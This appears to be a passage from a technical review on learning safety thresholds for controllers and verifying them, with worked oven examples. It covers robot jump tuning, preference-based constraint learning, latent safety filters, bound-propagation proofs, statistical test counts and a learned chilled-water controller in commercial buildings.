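The failure makes a threshold of 430 °F unlikely, but it is only weak evidence for 393 °F over 400 °F. The failure is always most probable under the lowest threshold that the successes permit. The estimate is therefore a little above 392 °F, and the prior largely determines how far above. If the true threshold is 410 °F, the estimate rises only after a hotter bake succeeds.

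Given an estimate of c, the model predicts that an untried setting will succeed with probability Φ((c − μ)/σ), where μ and σ are now the predicted value of q and its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If c is 400 °F, a setting with a predicted q of 390 ± 10 °F has an 84% chance of success. The tuning algorithm then weights each setting's expected improvement by this probability, as in constrained Bayesian optimization.

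Marco and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated problems with a known threshold. Its estimates of the threshold were off by about 5% of the constraint function's range, and were mostly too high because of the prior. Between 69 and 79% of its trials were safe, compared with 50 to 70% for methods that penalise failures with a bad score. SafeOpt, which must be given the threshold, could run on only one of the problems. All its trials there were safe, but it never left its initial safe region.

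### A quadruped finds its current limit

In the hardware test, the algorithm tuned four controller gains on Solo, a light four-legged robot with eight motors. Higher jumps need more current, but too much current makes the voltage drop, which triggers a safe mode that shuts down all the motors. The robot then lands badly and crashes. Marco and colleagues did not know how much current was too much. For each successful jump, they recorded the height and the sum of the eight motors' peak currents.

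In 50 trials, the robot crashed 10 times. Most of the high jumps came between trials 12 and 34, mixed in with the crashes. The best one, in trial 26, used gains close to those that made the robot crash. When the researchers repeated it ten times, the robot reached an average height of 0.784 metres with 104.5 amperes. Engineers' best jump on this robot by manual tuning was 0.65 metres. Marco and colleagues report an improvement of about 34%, measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. In total height, the new jump is 21% higher.

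The model estimated the threshold at 112.34 amperes. Marco and colleagues suggest storing this value for the robot's later safety mechanisms, but it would be a risky hard limit because it is higher than the current measured in any successful jump. The number also depends on how the researchers calculated it. The eight motors may reach their peaks at different moments, so the power supply may never have delivered 112 amperes at once. A safety mechanism that adds up the currents at each moment would need a different limit.

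If the engineers had instead guessed cautiously and set the limit at 100 amperes, the algorithm would have rejected the best jump as a failure.

### Learning a limit from comparisons

Some requirements, such as a comfortable ride, may have no single quantity to measure. People can still compare two runs, which Stenger and colleagues expect to be much easier than giving each run a number.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use such comparisons in a method called PbCRL. A person sees two runs of a robot, says which is safer, and labels each run as safe or unsafe. From these answers, a neural network learns a cost for every step. The costs of a run add up to a total Ĉ, and the network's training assumes that

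P(run 1 is judged safer than run 2) = s(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard model of comparisons. If the learned costs of two runs are −1 and 2, a person should prefer the first run with probability s(3), or about 95%.

Comparisons alone cannot determine a threshold, because adding 10 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. PbCRL therefore also uses safe and unsafe labels, treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary run that sits exactly at the threshold and has a cost of zero. The probability that a person calls a run safe is then s(−Ĉ). Nobody has to state the limit, because the network learns costs that are negative for safe runs and positive for unsafe ones. The policy then maximises reward while keeping its average learned cost at or below zero, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

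This average causes a difficulty, because the answers show which runs are worse but not by how much. Suppose the true limit on the average cost is 20, and four runs have true costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100. Their average of 25 breaks the limit. A network could learn costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2.5 for these runs. It would label every run correctly, but the average would be −0.125, so the policy would appear to meet the limit.

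Li and colleagues therefore add a *dead zone* δ. Training pushes the cost of unsafe runs above δ rather than just above zero. If this raises the last cost in the example from 2.5 to 3.5, the average becomes 0.125 and the policy correctly appears unsafe.

The experiments compared PbCRL with an oracle, an algorithm that knows the true cost and the true limit. They also included the plain Bradley-Terry model without a dead zone. These are the true average costs of the trained policies on three simulated navigation tasks:

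| Task | True limit | Oracle | PbCRL | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Press the right button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

On three other tasks, in which robots had to run within a speed limit, PbCRL also kept its average cost just below the true limit. It earned less reward than the oracle on all six tasks, by at most 13% on five of them and by 33% on the box task.

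The plain model exceeded the limit on the button task by 27%, even though it classified 82% of runs correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL. An engineer who compared only their accuracy would have picked the worse constraint.

Somebody has to choose the size of the dead zone, δ, and that choice changes the limit that the robot ends up obeying. On the goal task, the true average cost was 28 without a dead zone, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The researchers could tell that δ = 1 worked best because they knew the true costs. PbCRL also adjusts δ during training by comparing the share of runs that the network classifies as unsafe with the share that people label unsafe.

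No people took part in these control experiments. A program generated the answers to all 20,000 queries from the true cost and the true limit, so the answers were consistent in a way that human answers are not. In a separate test, the researchers corrupted some of the answers on the goal task. They measured how far the learned costs were from the true ones, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions:

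| Wrong answers | PbCRL | Plain model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

When one answer in ten was wrong, PbCRL's error more than doubled but stayed below the plain model's. When three in ten were wrong, PbCRL no longer had an advantage over the plain model.

### One limit for every task

The true limits in these experiments ranged from 5 to 40, because the researchers set them according to the difficulty of each task. They also tried a single limit of 20 everywhere. Rewards on the two hardest tasks collapsed to near zero for every method, including the oracle. RLSF in the table is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step:

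| Reward | Push, limit 35 | Push, limit 20 | Button, limit 40 | Button, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| Plain model | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should set a separate limit for each task, because a single limit for all tasks makes the methods impossible to tell apart. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but as a description of safety, such a limit is weak because it is based on what the algorithms can achieve. *SB-TRPO* criticised the usual limit of 25 for the same reason.

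The choice matters more when the labels come from people. On the button task, each collision counts as 1 towards the limit, so the program labelled a run with 39 collisions as safe. A person watching the same run would probably disagree. If people actually tolerate far fewer than 20 collisions, a method that learns their limit accurately will produce a robot that hardly presses any buttons. Fixing that would require a better robot or an easier task, because raising the limit would override the judgement the method was supposed to learn.

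### Where a learned constraint has to be right

Learning the whole boundary between safe and unsafe actions takes many samples, some of which end in failure. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) prove that a constraint for a particular policy can be wrong in most places without doing any harm.

One kind of safety filter replaces the policy's action with the closest action that the learned constraint permits. When the oven has b = 4 degrees left after subtracting the heat still on its way, heater settings from 0 to 0.5 are safe. If the policy outputs 0.7, the best correction is to 0.5, a change of 0.2.

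The constraint must permit 0.5. It must also forbid every unsafe setting that is at least as close to 0.7 as 0.5 is, which means everything above 0.5 and up to 0.9. These unsafe settings form the *critical set*. Mistakes elsewhere have no effect. If the constraint wrongly forbade 0.2 or wrongly permitted 0.95, the filter would still choose 0.5, because 0.5 is closer to 0.7. Massiani and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the filter to act exactly as it would with a perfect constraint, from every state from which failure can still be avoided.

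The learning algorithm can therefore follow the policy, filtered by the current estimate of the constraint, without searching for dangerous actions that the policy would never take. If the estimate wrongly permits a critical action, the filter will eventually select it, and the resulting failure corrects the estimate.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on the simulated spaceship that must hover above the ground. They started with a cautious constraint and collected 196 samples in 20 short flights, four of which ended in a crash. The learned constraint excluded 43% of the safe state-action pairs. Even so, the filtered policy's actions differed from the best possible ones by 2% of the control range on average, and by at most 10%.

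Replacing the policy with one that chose actions at random made every unsafe action in a savable state critical. The algorithm then had to learn almost the whole boundary, and after 197 samples its constraint excluded only 9% of the safe pairs.

A constraint of this kind is reliable only for the policy it was learned with. If the oven's policy changes and selects a setting of 0.95, the constraint wrongly permits it, and b falls from 4 to −3.6. Reinforcement learning changes the policy constantly, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how many samples a moving critical set requires.

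### Failure sets from images and words

A camera image may show a failure that no formula describes. In *latent safety filters*, a neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the world model, predicts how an action changes this state. A third network, trained on images labelled by people, classifies which latent states are failures. The filter then computes the states from which the system can still avoid failure, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but using the learned world model.

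*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* uses a simulation to show the difference between the last two steps. A robot arm has to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded run, the classifier reported a failure at time step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen. The filter identified failure as unavoidable at time step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

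The same paper tested a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. In 1,000 of the 1,300 training recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 the operators spilled the sweets on purpose. The researchers then filtered a policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag and therefore tended to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 runs with it. In three of those four runs it lost a single sweet.

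The filter also worked on bags of other colours but failed on two other types of sweets, whose bags were stiffer. According to the paper, the encoder recognised the new bags, but the world model could not predict how they would move. A label such as "spilled" may apply to any bag, but the set of states from which a spill can still be prevented has to be relearned when the physics changes.

Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. In a driving simulation from the same paper, the world model's training data included no right turns, so the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. Missing examples of failure are more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) considers a world model whose data never include the robot entering the failure set, so the filter has to rely on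 imagined futures unlike anything in the training data.

An engineer can check beforehand whether the images contain the necessary information. For the pan of wax that must stay below 72 °C, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on colour images. It labelled 87% of them correctly, but most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With infrared images it was 98%. Kim and colleagues also estimated that a colour image removes 22% of the uncertainty about safety, and an infrared image 80%.

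The encoder can lose information too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* studies a robot that can detect an obstacle only through its camera. If the encoder leaves out the obstacle, the filter can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones and has to reject both. At the same calibration level, a filter on a latent state trained for safety rejected about half as many safe actions as filters on two other latent states.

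In *AnySafe*, the operator specifies a failure by supplying an image of the situation to avoid, and the failure set depends on a calibrated similarity threshold. During training, any image from the data can serve as the constraint, so the filter does not need retraining for each new one.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses written constraints instead. Its failed runs show how narrow such a constraint can be. In a stacking task, the filter did not enforce collision avoidance, and the arm increasingly hit the blocks it had already stacked. In other tasks, the robot trembled in front of an obstacle and never finished, because the filter kept overriding a controller that had only one plan.

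### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses only safe demonstrations to infer which other paths must be unsafe, so nobody has to cause a failure to demonstrate the danger. Methods of this kind usually assume that the expert does the task as well as the constraints allow, so any better path the expert doesn't take must break a constraint.

Suppose a driver always makes a detour around a stretch of warehouse floor with three squares, A, B and C. The direct path crosses all three, so at least one must be unsafe. If the driver crosses A and C on other trips, the unsafe square is B. The method in the paper divides the space into a grid and searches for sets of unsafe cells consistent with all the demonstrations and all the inferred unsafe paths. This inference assumes that the expert would take the direct path if it were safe. If the driver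 avoids B only out of habit, the method can mark B as unsafe when it is harmless.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inferred set includes the states from which failure is inevitable as well as those in which it has already happened, because an expert avoids both.

An experienced baker, for example, never lets the oven reach 390 °F while it is still heating at 8 degrees per minute, because it would then pass 400 °F whatever the baker did. An algorithm that learns from the baker's behaviour therefore learns the boundary b = 0 rather than the 400 °F threshold. This is useful for controlling the same oven, since the difficult calculation is already done.

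The learned constraint can be dangerous for a different oven. The heating rate of the baker's oven halves each minute, so at 380 °F with a rate of 8 the temperature rises by another 16 degrees, to 396 °F. If the rate of a second oven falls by only a third each minute, the temperature rises by another 24 degrees, to 404 °F. The learned constraint would permit this state in both ovens. The 400 °F threshold applies to both if they contain the same fuse.

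### Finding a boundary without crossing it

Three successful bakes at up to 392 °F are consistent with a fuse that blows at 393 °F and with one that blows at 500 °F. Further bakes at lower temperatures do not help distinguish between them. Without other information about the fuse, only a failure can set an upper limit on the threshold.

In other problems, the threshold is known and only the safety function is unknown. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) study robots such as a rover on unfamiliar ground, where a state is unsafe if its hazard exceeds a known number. If the limit is 10 and the rover measures a hazard of 3, it has a margin of 7. Starting from a safe area, it can expand the region it knows to be safe much as SafeOpt does, again with a bound on the norm of the hazard function. If the limit were unknown, the rover could not calculate a margin from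 its measurement, so it could not begin expanding the region.

In all the experiments that learned a limit, failures had only minor consequences. Solo is light enough to crash ten times, sweets are easy to pick up, and simulated collisions damage nothing. Where a failure would destroy the machine or injure someone, the examples have to come from a simulator, from records of past accidents, or from people who can recognise danger before it causes harm.

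An operator who aborts a trial provides such a judgement, but the algorithm then learns the operator's stopping point. If the operator stops every bake at 380 °F, GPCR will place the threshold just above the hottest completed bake, even if the fuse would survive until 410 °F. This limit is acceptable if losing 30 degrees does not matter, but it reflects the operator's caution, so it would be wrong to quote it later as a property of the fuse.

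Sometimes an engineer can also estimate the threshold without making the machine fail. Marco and colleagues mention that an expert could have estimated Solo's current limit from the motor manufacturer's data. For the oven, the engineer could buy a dozen identical fuses and heat them on a workbench until they blow. If the first fails at 404 °F and the last at 416 °F, 400 °F is a reasonable starting point for the limit, to be lowered further to allow for variation between batches. The tuning algorithm can then approach this stated threshold without blowing a fuse.

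## Verifying that a controller meets its specification

Once an engineer has a limit, such as 400 °F for the fuse, they still need to check that the controller keeps the oven within it and that staying within it prevents the real failure. A controller can keep the air temperature within its limit while the fuse, which is next to the heating element, overheats and blows.

A proof cannot detect this mistake. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a formal proof as showing that a system satisfies its safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond. Tests and run-time monitors cannot detect the mistake either if they compute the same function g from the same sensor. All three answer only the first question. Testers learn something about the second if they also open the oven after each bake and look at the fuse.

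### Proving a condition for every state

The oven that stores heat has to keep b = 400 − T − 2r at or above zero, and each minute b falls by 8u, where u is the heater setting. Suppose that the learned controller is a neural network with a single unit, which computes

u = 0.05b − 0.2

and outputs 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Simulating a thousand starting states would leave the states between them unchecked. A proof has to show that b − 8u ≥ 0 for every b ≥ 0.

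If b is above 24, the heater runs at full power and b is still at least 16 a minute later. That leaves the range from 0 to 24. The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which, as *TorchLean* (2026) explains, passes a whole box of possible inputs forward through the network. For each range, the check combines the lowest b with the highest u. If the result is negative, it splits the range in half and tries again:

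| Range of b | Range of u | Lowest possible next b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 0 to 1 | −8 | Unclear, split |
| 0 to 12 | 0 to 0.4 | −3.2 | Unclear, split |
| 12 to 24 | 0.4 to 1 | 4 | Safe |
| 0 to 6 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.8 | Unclear, split |
| 6 to 12 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2.8 | Safe |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| 3 to 6 | 0 to 0.1 | 2.2 | Safe |

The four safe ranges cover everything from 0 to 24, so the condition holds for every state. The smallest ranges are near b = 0, where the controller has the least room for error.

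The first row is unclear only because it combines b = 0 with u = 1, which never occur together. *Linear bound propagation* avoids many such impossible combinations by tracking how u depends on b. Between b = 0 and b = 24, u is at most b/24, so the next b is at least b − 8b/24 = 2b/3. This is never negative, so the method needs no splits.

An engineer can also use a *satisfiability solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy given equations and inequalities, to look for a state with b ≥ 0 and b − 8u < 0. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the controller is safe. If the network computed 0.05b + 0.1 instead, the solver could return b = 0, where the heater runs at 0.1 and b drops to −0.8. Engineers often retrain the network on such counterexamples and repeat the check. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026)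 avoids this cycle by propagating whole sets of states through the network during training.

### How far proofs scale

In practice, barrier functions are often neural networks, and in continuous time the proof also has to cover how quickly the barrier's value changes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to these rates of change. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and if the result for one is unclear, splits it along its longest edge.

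The researchers completely verified six barrier functions on a desktop computer. The quickest check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a satisfiability solver. They tried dReal on four of the six problems, and it timed out on two. Their method took 36 minutes on the hardest problem and examined about three million regions.

None of these systems had more than four state variables. The number of regions grows as quickly with each extra variable as the number of grid points in reachability analysis. Larger networks also loosen the bounds and slow down the solvers.

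Some systems have a structure that avoids this growth. In the oven's equations, raising the temperature, heating rate or heater setting never lowers the temperature or heating rate in the next minute. The hottest corner of a box of states therefore leads to the hottest possible next state, so one simulation from that corner bounds the result for the whole box. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property to train and check neural barriers. They certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 787 seconds, with 13,666 simulator samples. On a model of competing populations, two other methods worked with two state variables but did not finish within 12 hours with three.

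The method requires a "too high" failure set, meaning that raising any variable of a failed state leaves it failed. Any controller it designs must also preserve the order, so a hotter state may never get a lower heater setting, whereas an ordinary thermostat turns the heat down as the temperature rises. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can represent any system inside a larger order-preserving one, but they demonstrate the method on systems that already preserve order. Factors other than size can also make a problem difficult, and a biological model with 1,000 variables took almost four hours.

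All these proofs apply to a model or simulator. As El Mabsout points out, verification requires a model accurate enough to support the guarantee.

The verifier is also a program and can contain errors, such as incorrect rounding. *TorchLean* therefore lets an outside verifier propose bounds and uses the proof-checking language Lean to recompute them. In the last row of the table, a claimed bound of 2 would pass because it is weaker than the recomputed 2.2. The checker would reject a claimed bound of 2.5, even though it is true, unless the checker could prove that bound another way. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, identifies a similar gap between outside solvers and proof assistants. It points to tools that replay a solver's result inside the proof assistant instead of accepting it as an axiom.

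### When the learned barrier is slightly wrong

Sometimes an engineer can show only that a learned barrier is nearly correct. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the guarantee that still holds when the barrier's error is at most ε.

They learn two functions from an expert controller that is already safe. The function q(x) scores a state x, and Q(x, u) scores an action u in that state. For both, zero or positive means safe. The safety filter needs only Q, so it can judge an action without a model that predicts the next state. The learned functions must satisfy two conditions:

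Q(x, expert's action) ≥ βq(x) − ε

q(next state) ≥ Q(x, u) − ε for every action u.

The designer chooses β between 0 and 1. If ε were zero, every action with Q ≥ 0 would lead to a state with q ≥ 0, and these actions would always include the expert's.

With errors, q may fall slightly below zero. Suppose that it is currently at least −m. The first condition then guarantees that the expert's action scores at least −βm − ε, so the engineer relaxes the filter to permit every action with that score or better. Otherwise the filter might find no permitted action. By the second condition, any permitted action leads to a state with q of at least −βm − 2ε. The system stays within the original shortfall m if

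βm + 2ε = m, which gives m = 2ε/(1 − β).

The guaranteed set therefore contains all states with q ≥ −2ε/(1 − β). It extends slightly beyond the states that the learned function classifies as safe. To keep the guaranteed set out of the failure set, the engineer tightens the original limits by 2ε/(1 − β) before training.

He, Shi and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that drives among obstacles. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.083, the formula requires a tightening of 0.184. They subtracted 0.2 from every margin, so they trained for a top speed of 0.8 instead of 1 and a position limit of 2.4 instead of 2.6. If β were 0.9 and the error stayed the same, the tightening would have to be 1.66, more than the vehicle's entire speed range. The same group's earlier analysis in *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) required considerably more tightening.

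The value of ε is the weakest part of the guarantee. The researchers found that the conditions held with ε = 0.083 at all the training samples and used a statistical inequality to extend this to other states with high confidence. Such a test can bound the share of states with a larger error but cannot rule them out. Networks also tend to have smaller errors on their training samples than on other states. The guarantee would hold with certainty if linear bounds established ε for every state.

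The 2025 paper also learns a barrier by reinforcement learning, without an expert. This version has no such guarantee because it corresponds to β = 1, where 2ε/(1 − β) is not finite, and because its learning error may be unbounded.

### Counting runs without a failure

If an engineer has no suitable model, or the network is too large for a proof, they can only test the controller. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), statistical methods work for any learned component, whereas model-based proofs often depend on the type of network.

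Suppose that a controller fails with probability p in each bake. The chance of n independent bakes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below α, a clean test is good evidence that the true probability is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p shows that, after n clean runs, the failure probability is below

1 − α^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is roughly 3/n. The confidence describes the test: a controller with a higher failure probability would pass at most 5% of the time.

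| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Time for one oven at three bakes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 273 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 2.7 million years |

A single failure during testing raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. An oven that should have at most a 1% chance of overheating in 1,000 bakes needs the number of runs in the third row. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to demonstrate it.

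By the same formula, the filter that lifted the pan of wax in all 20 robot trials could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. For the filters that prevented every spill of sweets in 60 trials, the limit is 4.9%.

### What invalidates the count

The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. If testers always start with a cold oven, 2,995 clean bakes provide no evidence about an oven that is still hot from the previous loaf. Proofs have a similar restriction. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that a proof covers a defined operating domain, while a statistical guarantee covers the distribution that supplied the data. The proof is certain inside its domain but doesn't apply outside it, just as the statistical guarantee doesn't apply to a different distribution.

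The runs must also be independent. Suppose testers run 300 bakes in each of ten ovens, and failures depend mostly on how the factory wired each oven. The 3,000 bakes then provide little more evidence than ten runs would, and ten clean runs show only that the failure probability is below 26%.

Retraining produces a different controller, so the old test runs count for the new one only if there is an argument that the change is harmless. Without one, a manufacturer who updates the software every month would need 2,995 new bakes each time. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version passes by luck. If 20 successive versions all fail once in 1,000 bakes, each has a 5% chance of passing the test, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A proof can handle small updates better. The guarantee in *Information-Theoretic Limits* covers every network whose parameters lie within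 a stated distance of the original, so retraining that stays within that distance needs no new proof.

### Rare failures in simulation

A simulator can produce rare dangers more often than they occur in reality. Suppose that the oven overheats only during a power surge, which happens in one bake in 10,000. The engineer simulates 1,000 bakes with a surge in every tenth one, and 20 of them overheat. Surges were 1,000 times too common, so each failure counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimated risk is

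20/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in 100,000 per bake.

Without this technique, called *importance sampling*, the engineer would need about a million simulated bakes to see 20 failures.

Another technique, *multilevel splitting*, divides a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose one bake in 100 reaches 385 °F, one in 100 of those reaches 395 °F, and one in 100 of those passes 400 °F. The overall risk is one in a million, but the engineer can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand runs by restarting the simulation from the states in which earlier runs reached the previous stage.

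Both techniques reduce the number of runs needed, but they do not correct errors in the simulator. If surges actually occur in one bake in 1,000, the true risk in the first example is ten times the estimate. He, Fan and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can lead engineers to severely underestimate risk.

Engineers can also combine tests with proofs. Suppose a proof shows the oven cannot overheat as long as its sensor is wrong by at most 3 degrees. Testers then need to test only the sensor, which they can do without endangering the oven. If the error stays within 3 degrees in 2,995 independent bakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of overheating is below 0.001 per bake, provided the rest of the model is right. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a software framework for combining tests and proofs. On two example systems, it gave a stronger result than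 testing alone for the same amount of testing.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. If they do not, a simpler *fallback controller* can take over. For the oven, the monitor can compare each new heating rate with the predicted value r/2 + 4u. At r = 6 and u = 0.5, the prediction is 5. If the measured rate is 6.5 and sensor error cannot explain the difference, the heater is stronger than modeled or something else is heating the oven. The fallback controller then switches the heater off.

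The monitor must detect the problem while the fallback can still prevent the failure. A filter based on too low an estimate of the heater's power can allow enough heating within a minute to make failure unavoidable, so it needs a reserve. Suppose that full power adds 6 degrees per minute to the heating rate instead of 4, so b falls by 12u. If the filter requires 8u ≤ b − 4 instead of 8u ≤ b, and keeps the heater off when b is below 4, it allows only half power at b = 8. Then b falls to 2, the monitor detects the mismatch, and the fallback keeps the oven below 400 °F. This reserve of 4 degrees is enough only if the heater adds at most 6 degrees per minute. The fallback also works only if the heater switches off.

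A monitor can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose tests show that the controller needs the fallback in fewer than 1 in 1,000 bakes, and that the monitor and fallback fail in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases. The combined risk is then below 1 in 100,000. The two tests take 2,995 and 299 clean runs instead of 299,572, although the confidence that both limits hold is only 90%. However, the 299 runs have to be emergencies, so testers must create them deliberately, for example by installing a stronger heater. These emergencies must also resemble those that occur in use.

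Bensalem and colleagues distinguish monitors for a learned component from monitors for the whole system. A component monitor might detect that a camera image is unlike the training data, while a system monitor checks whether a vehicle keeps its distance. Combining information from both can prevent unnecessary interventions, because misclassifying an object may not affect what the vehicle does.

### Which guarantees are achievable

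Bensalem and colleagues argue that a deterministic guarantee, meaning no failures, is infeasible in practice for learning-enabled systems, mainly because the environment contains situations that nobody foresaw during design. They add that formal methods cannot handle the largest networks, and that the usual measures of test coverage correlate only weakly with defects. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program may be free of faults, but failures of neural networks are too easy to find for the same claim about them to be plausible.

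Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee for the network together with a monitor. The monitor groups the network's past decisions into boxes of similar cases, some containing good decisions and others bad ones. It accepts a new decision that falls into a good box and rejects one that falls into a bad box. If a good box contains 299 independent correct decisions and no wrong ones, the formula for clean runs gives an error rate below 1% for future cases in that box. A second calculation estimates how often future cases will fall into any of the known boxes. They leave combining the two calculations to future work, so the guarantee for the whole component is not yet complete.

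He, Fan and colleagues agree that deterministic proof is impractical for systems such as self-driving cars and household robots, but want more than an estimate from tests. They call for a proof that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold, which engineers then lower step by step. The proof would model conditions such as weather by how often they naturally occur, and assume the worst reasonable behaviour from anything that reacts to the machine. It would therefore depend on those frequencies and the assumed limits on behaviour being right. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, also finds probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but cautions that they may miss rare events and are hard to combine with conventional verification.

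The 2025 and 2026 proofs weaken the argument about scale. Vertovec and colleagues verified neural barriers over every state in a region, and Alavi and colleagues did so for thousands of variables. The proofs do not weaken the argument about the environment, because both take the system's behaviour and the range of possible states as given.

That argument is strong for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images, since nobody can define the set of all images that might show one, but it is much weaker for an oven controller that receives two numbers. An engineer can prove that such a controller is safe at every temperature and heating rate in the model, even though it was learned from data. The remaining uncertainty is about the heater, the sensor and the surroundings, and it would also exist if the same oven used a conventional thermostat.

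## Temperature limits in plants run by learned controllers

Learned controllers already run cooling systems and at least one chemical process, but there are few published details of the temperature limits they work within. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

Google's data centres are the best-known early case. A 2016 report credited a neural network's recommendations with a 40% cut in cooling energy, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a DeepMind system for the same data centres that chose cooling settings every five minutes within safety constraints. *A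 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was. The survey instead counts two later trials in commercial buildings.

### Supply water at 45 °F

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with the building-controls company Trane at a university campus and at a site combining shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites have plants that chill water, which then cools the air. Every five minutes, a learned program called BCOOLER recommended settings such as each chiller's target temperature and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

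BCOOLER had 59 limits on its own commands and 24 on sensor readings. A command limit might cap a chiller's target at 42 °F. BCOOLER could obey such limits with certainty by never recommending a forbidden setting. A sensor limit might require the supply water to stay at or below 45 °F, so that

g = 45 − (highest supply temperature in the next 15 minutes).

Weather and demand also affect this temperature, so nobody could guarantee that it would stay within the limit. The buildings could tolerate small violations, which suggests using a penalty, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. Instead, they filtered out settings that were predicted to violate the limit.

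BCOOLER uses ten neural networks to predict the highest temperature that each of about 100,000 possible settings would cause. It adds one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discards the setting if the sum exceeds 45 °F. For example, a setting with an average of 44.6 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, because the sum is 44.9 °F, but fails if the standard deviation is 0.6 °F, because the sum is 45.2 °F. BCOOLER usually picks the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it explores a promising alternative.

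The margin is therefore wide where the networks' predictions differ and narrow where they are similar, including where they are all wrong. Even if the standard deviation describes the prediction error correctly and the error follows a bell curve, a setting that leaves exactly this margin would break the limit 16% of the time. The reward also pushes BCOOLER toward such settings, because chillers generally use less energy to produce warmer water.

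A 15-minute forecast was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the chillers, another rule prevented them from switching on or off more than once every two hours, so shutting one down too early could leave the building short of cooling long after the forecast ended. Engineers therefore used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the learned model.

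The plant's existing rule-based controller took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, which the paper does not specify, or if no permitted setting was left. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off. The building management system separately checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based controller in charge on alternate days. BCOOLER saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

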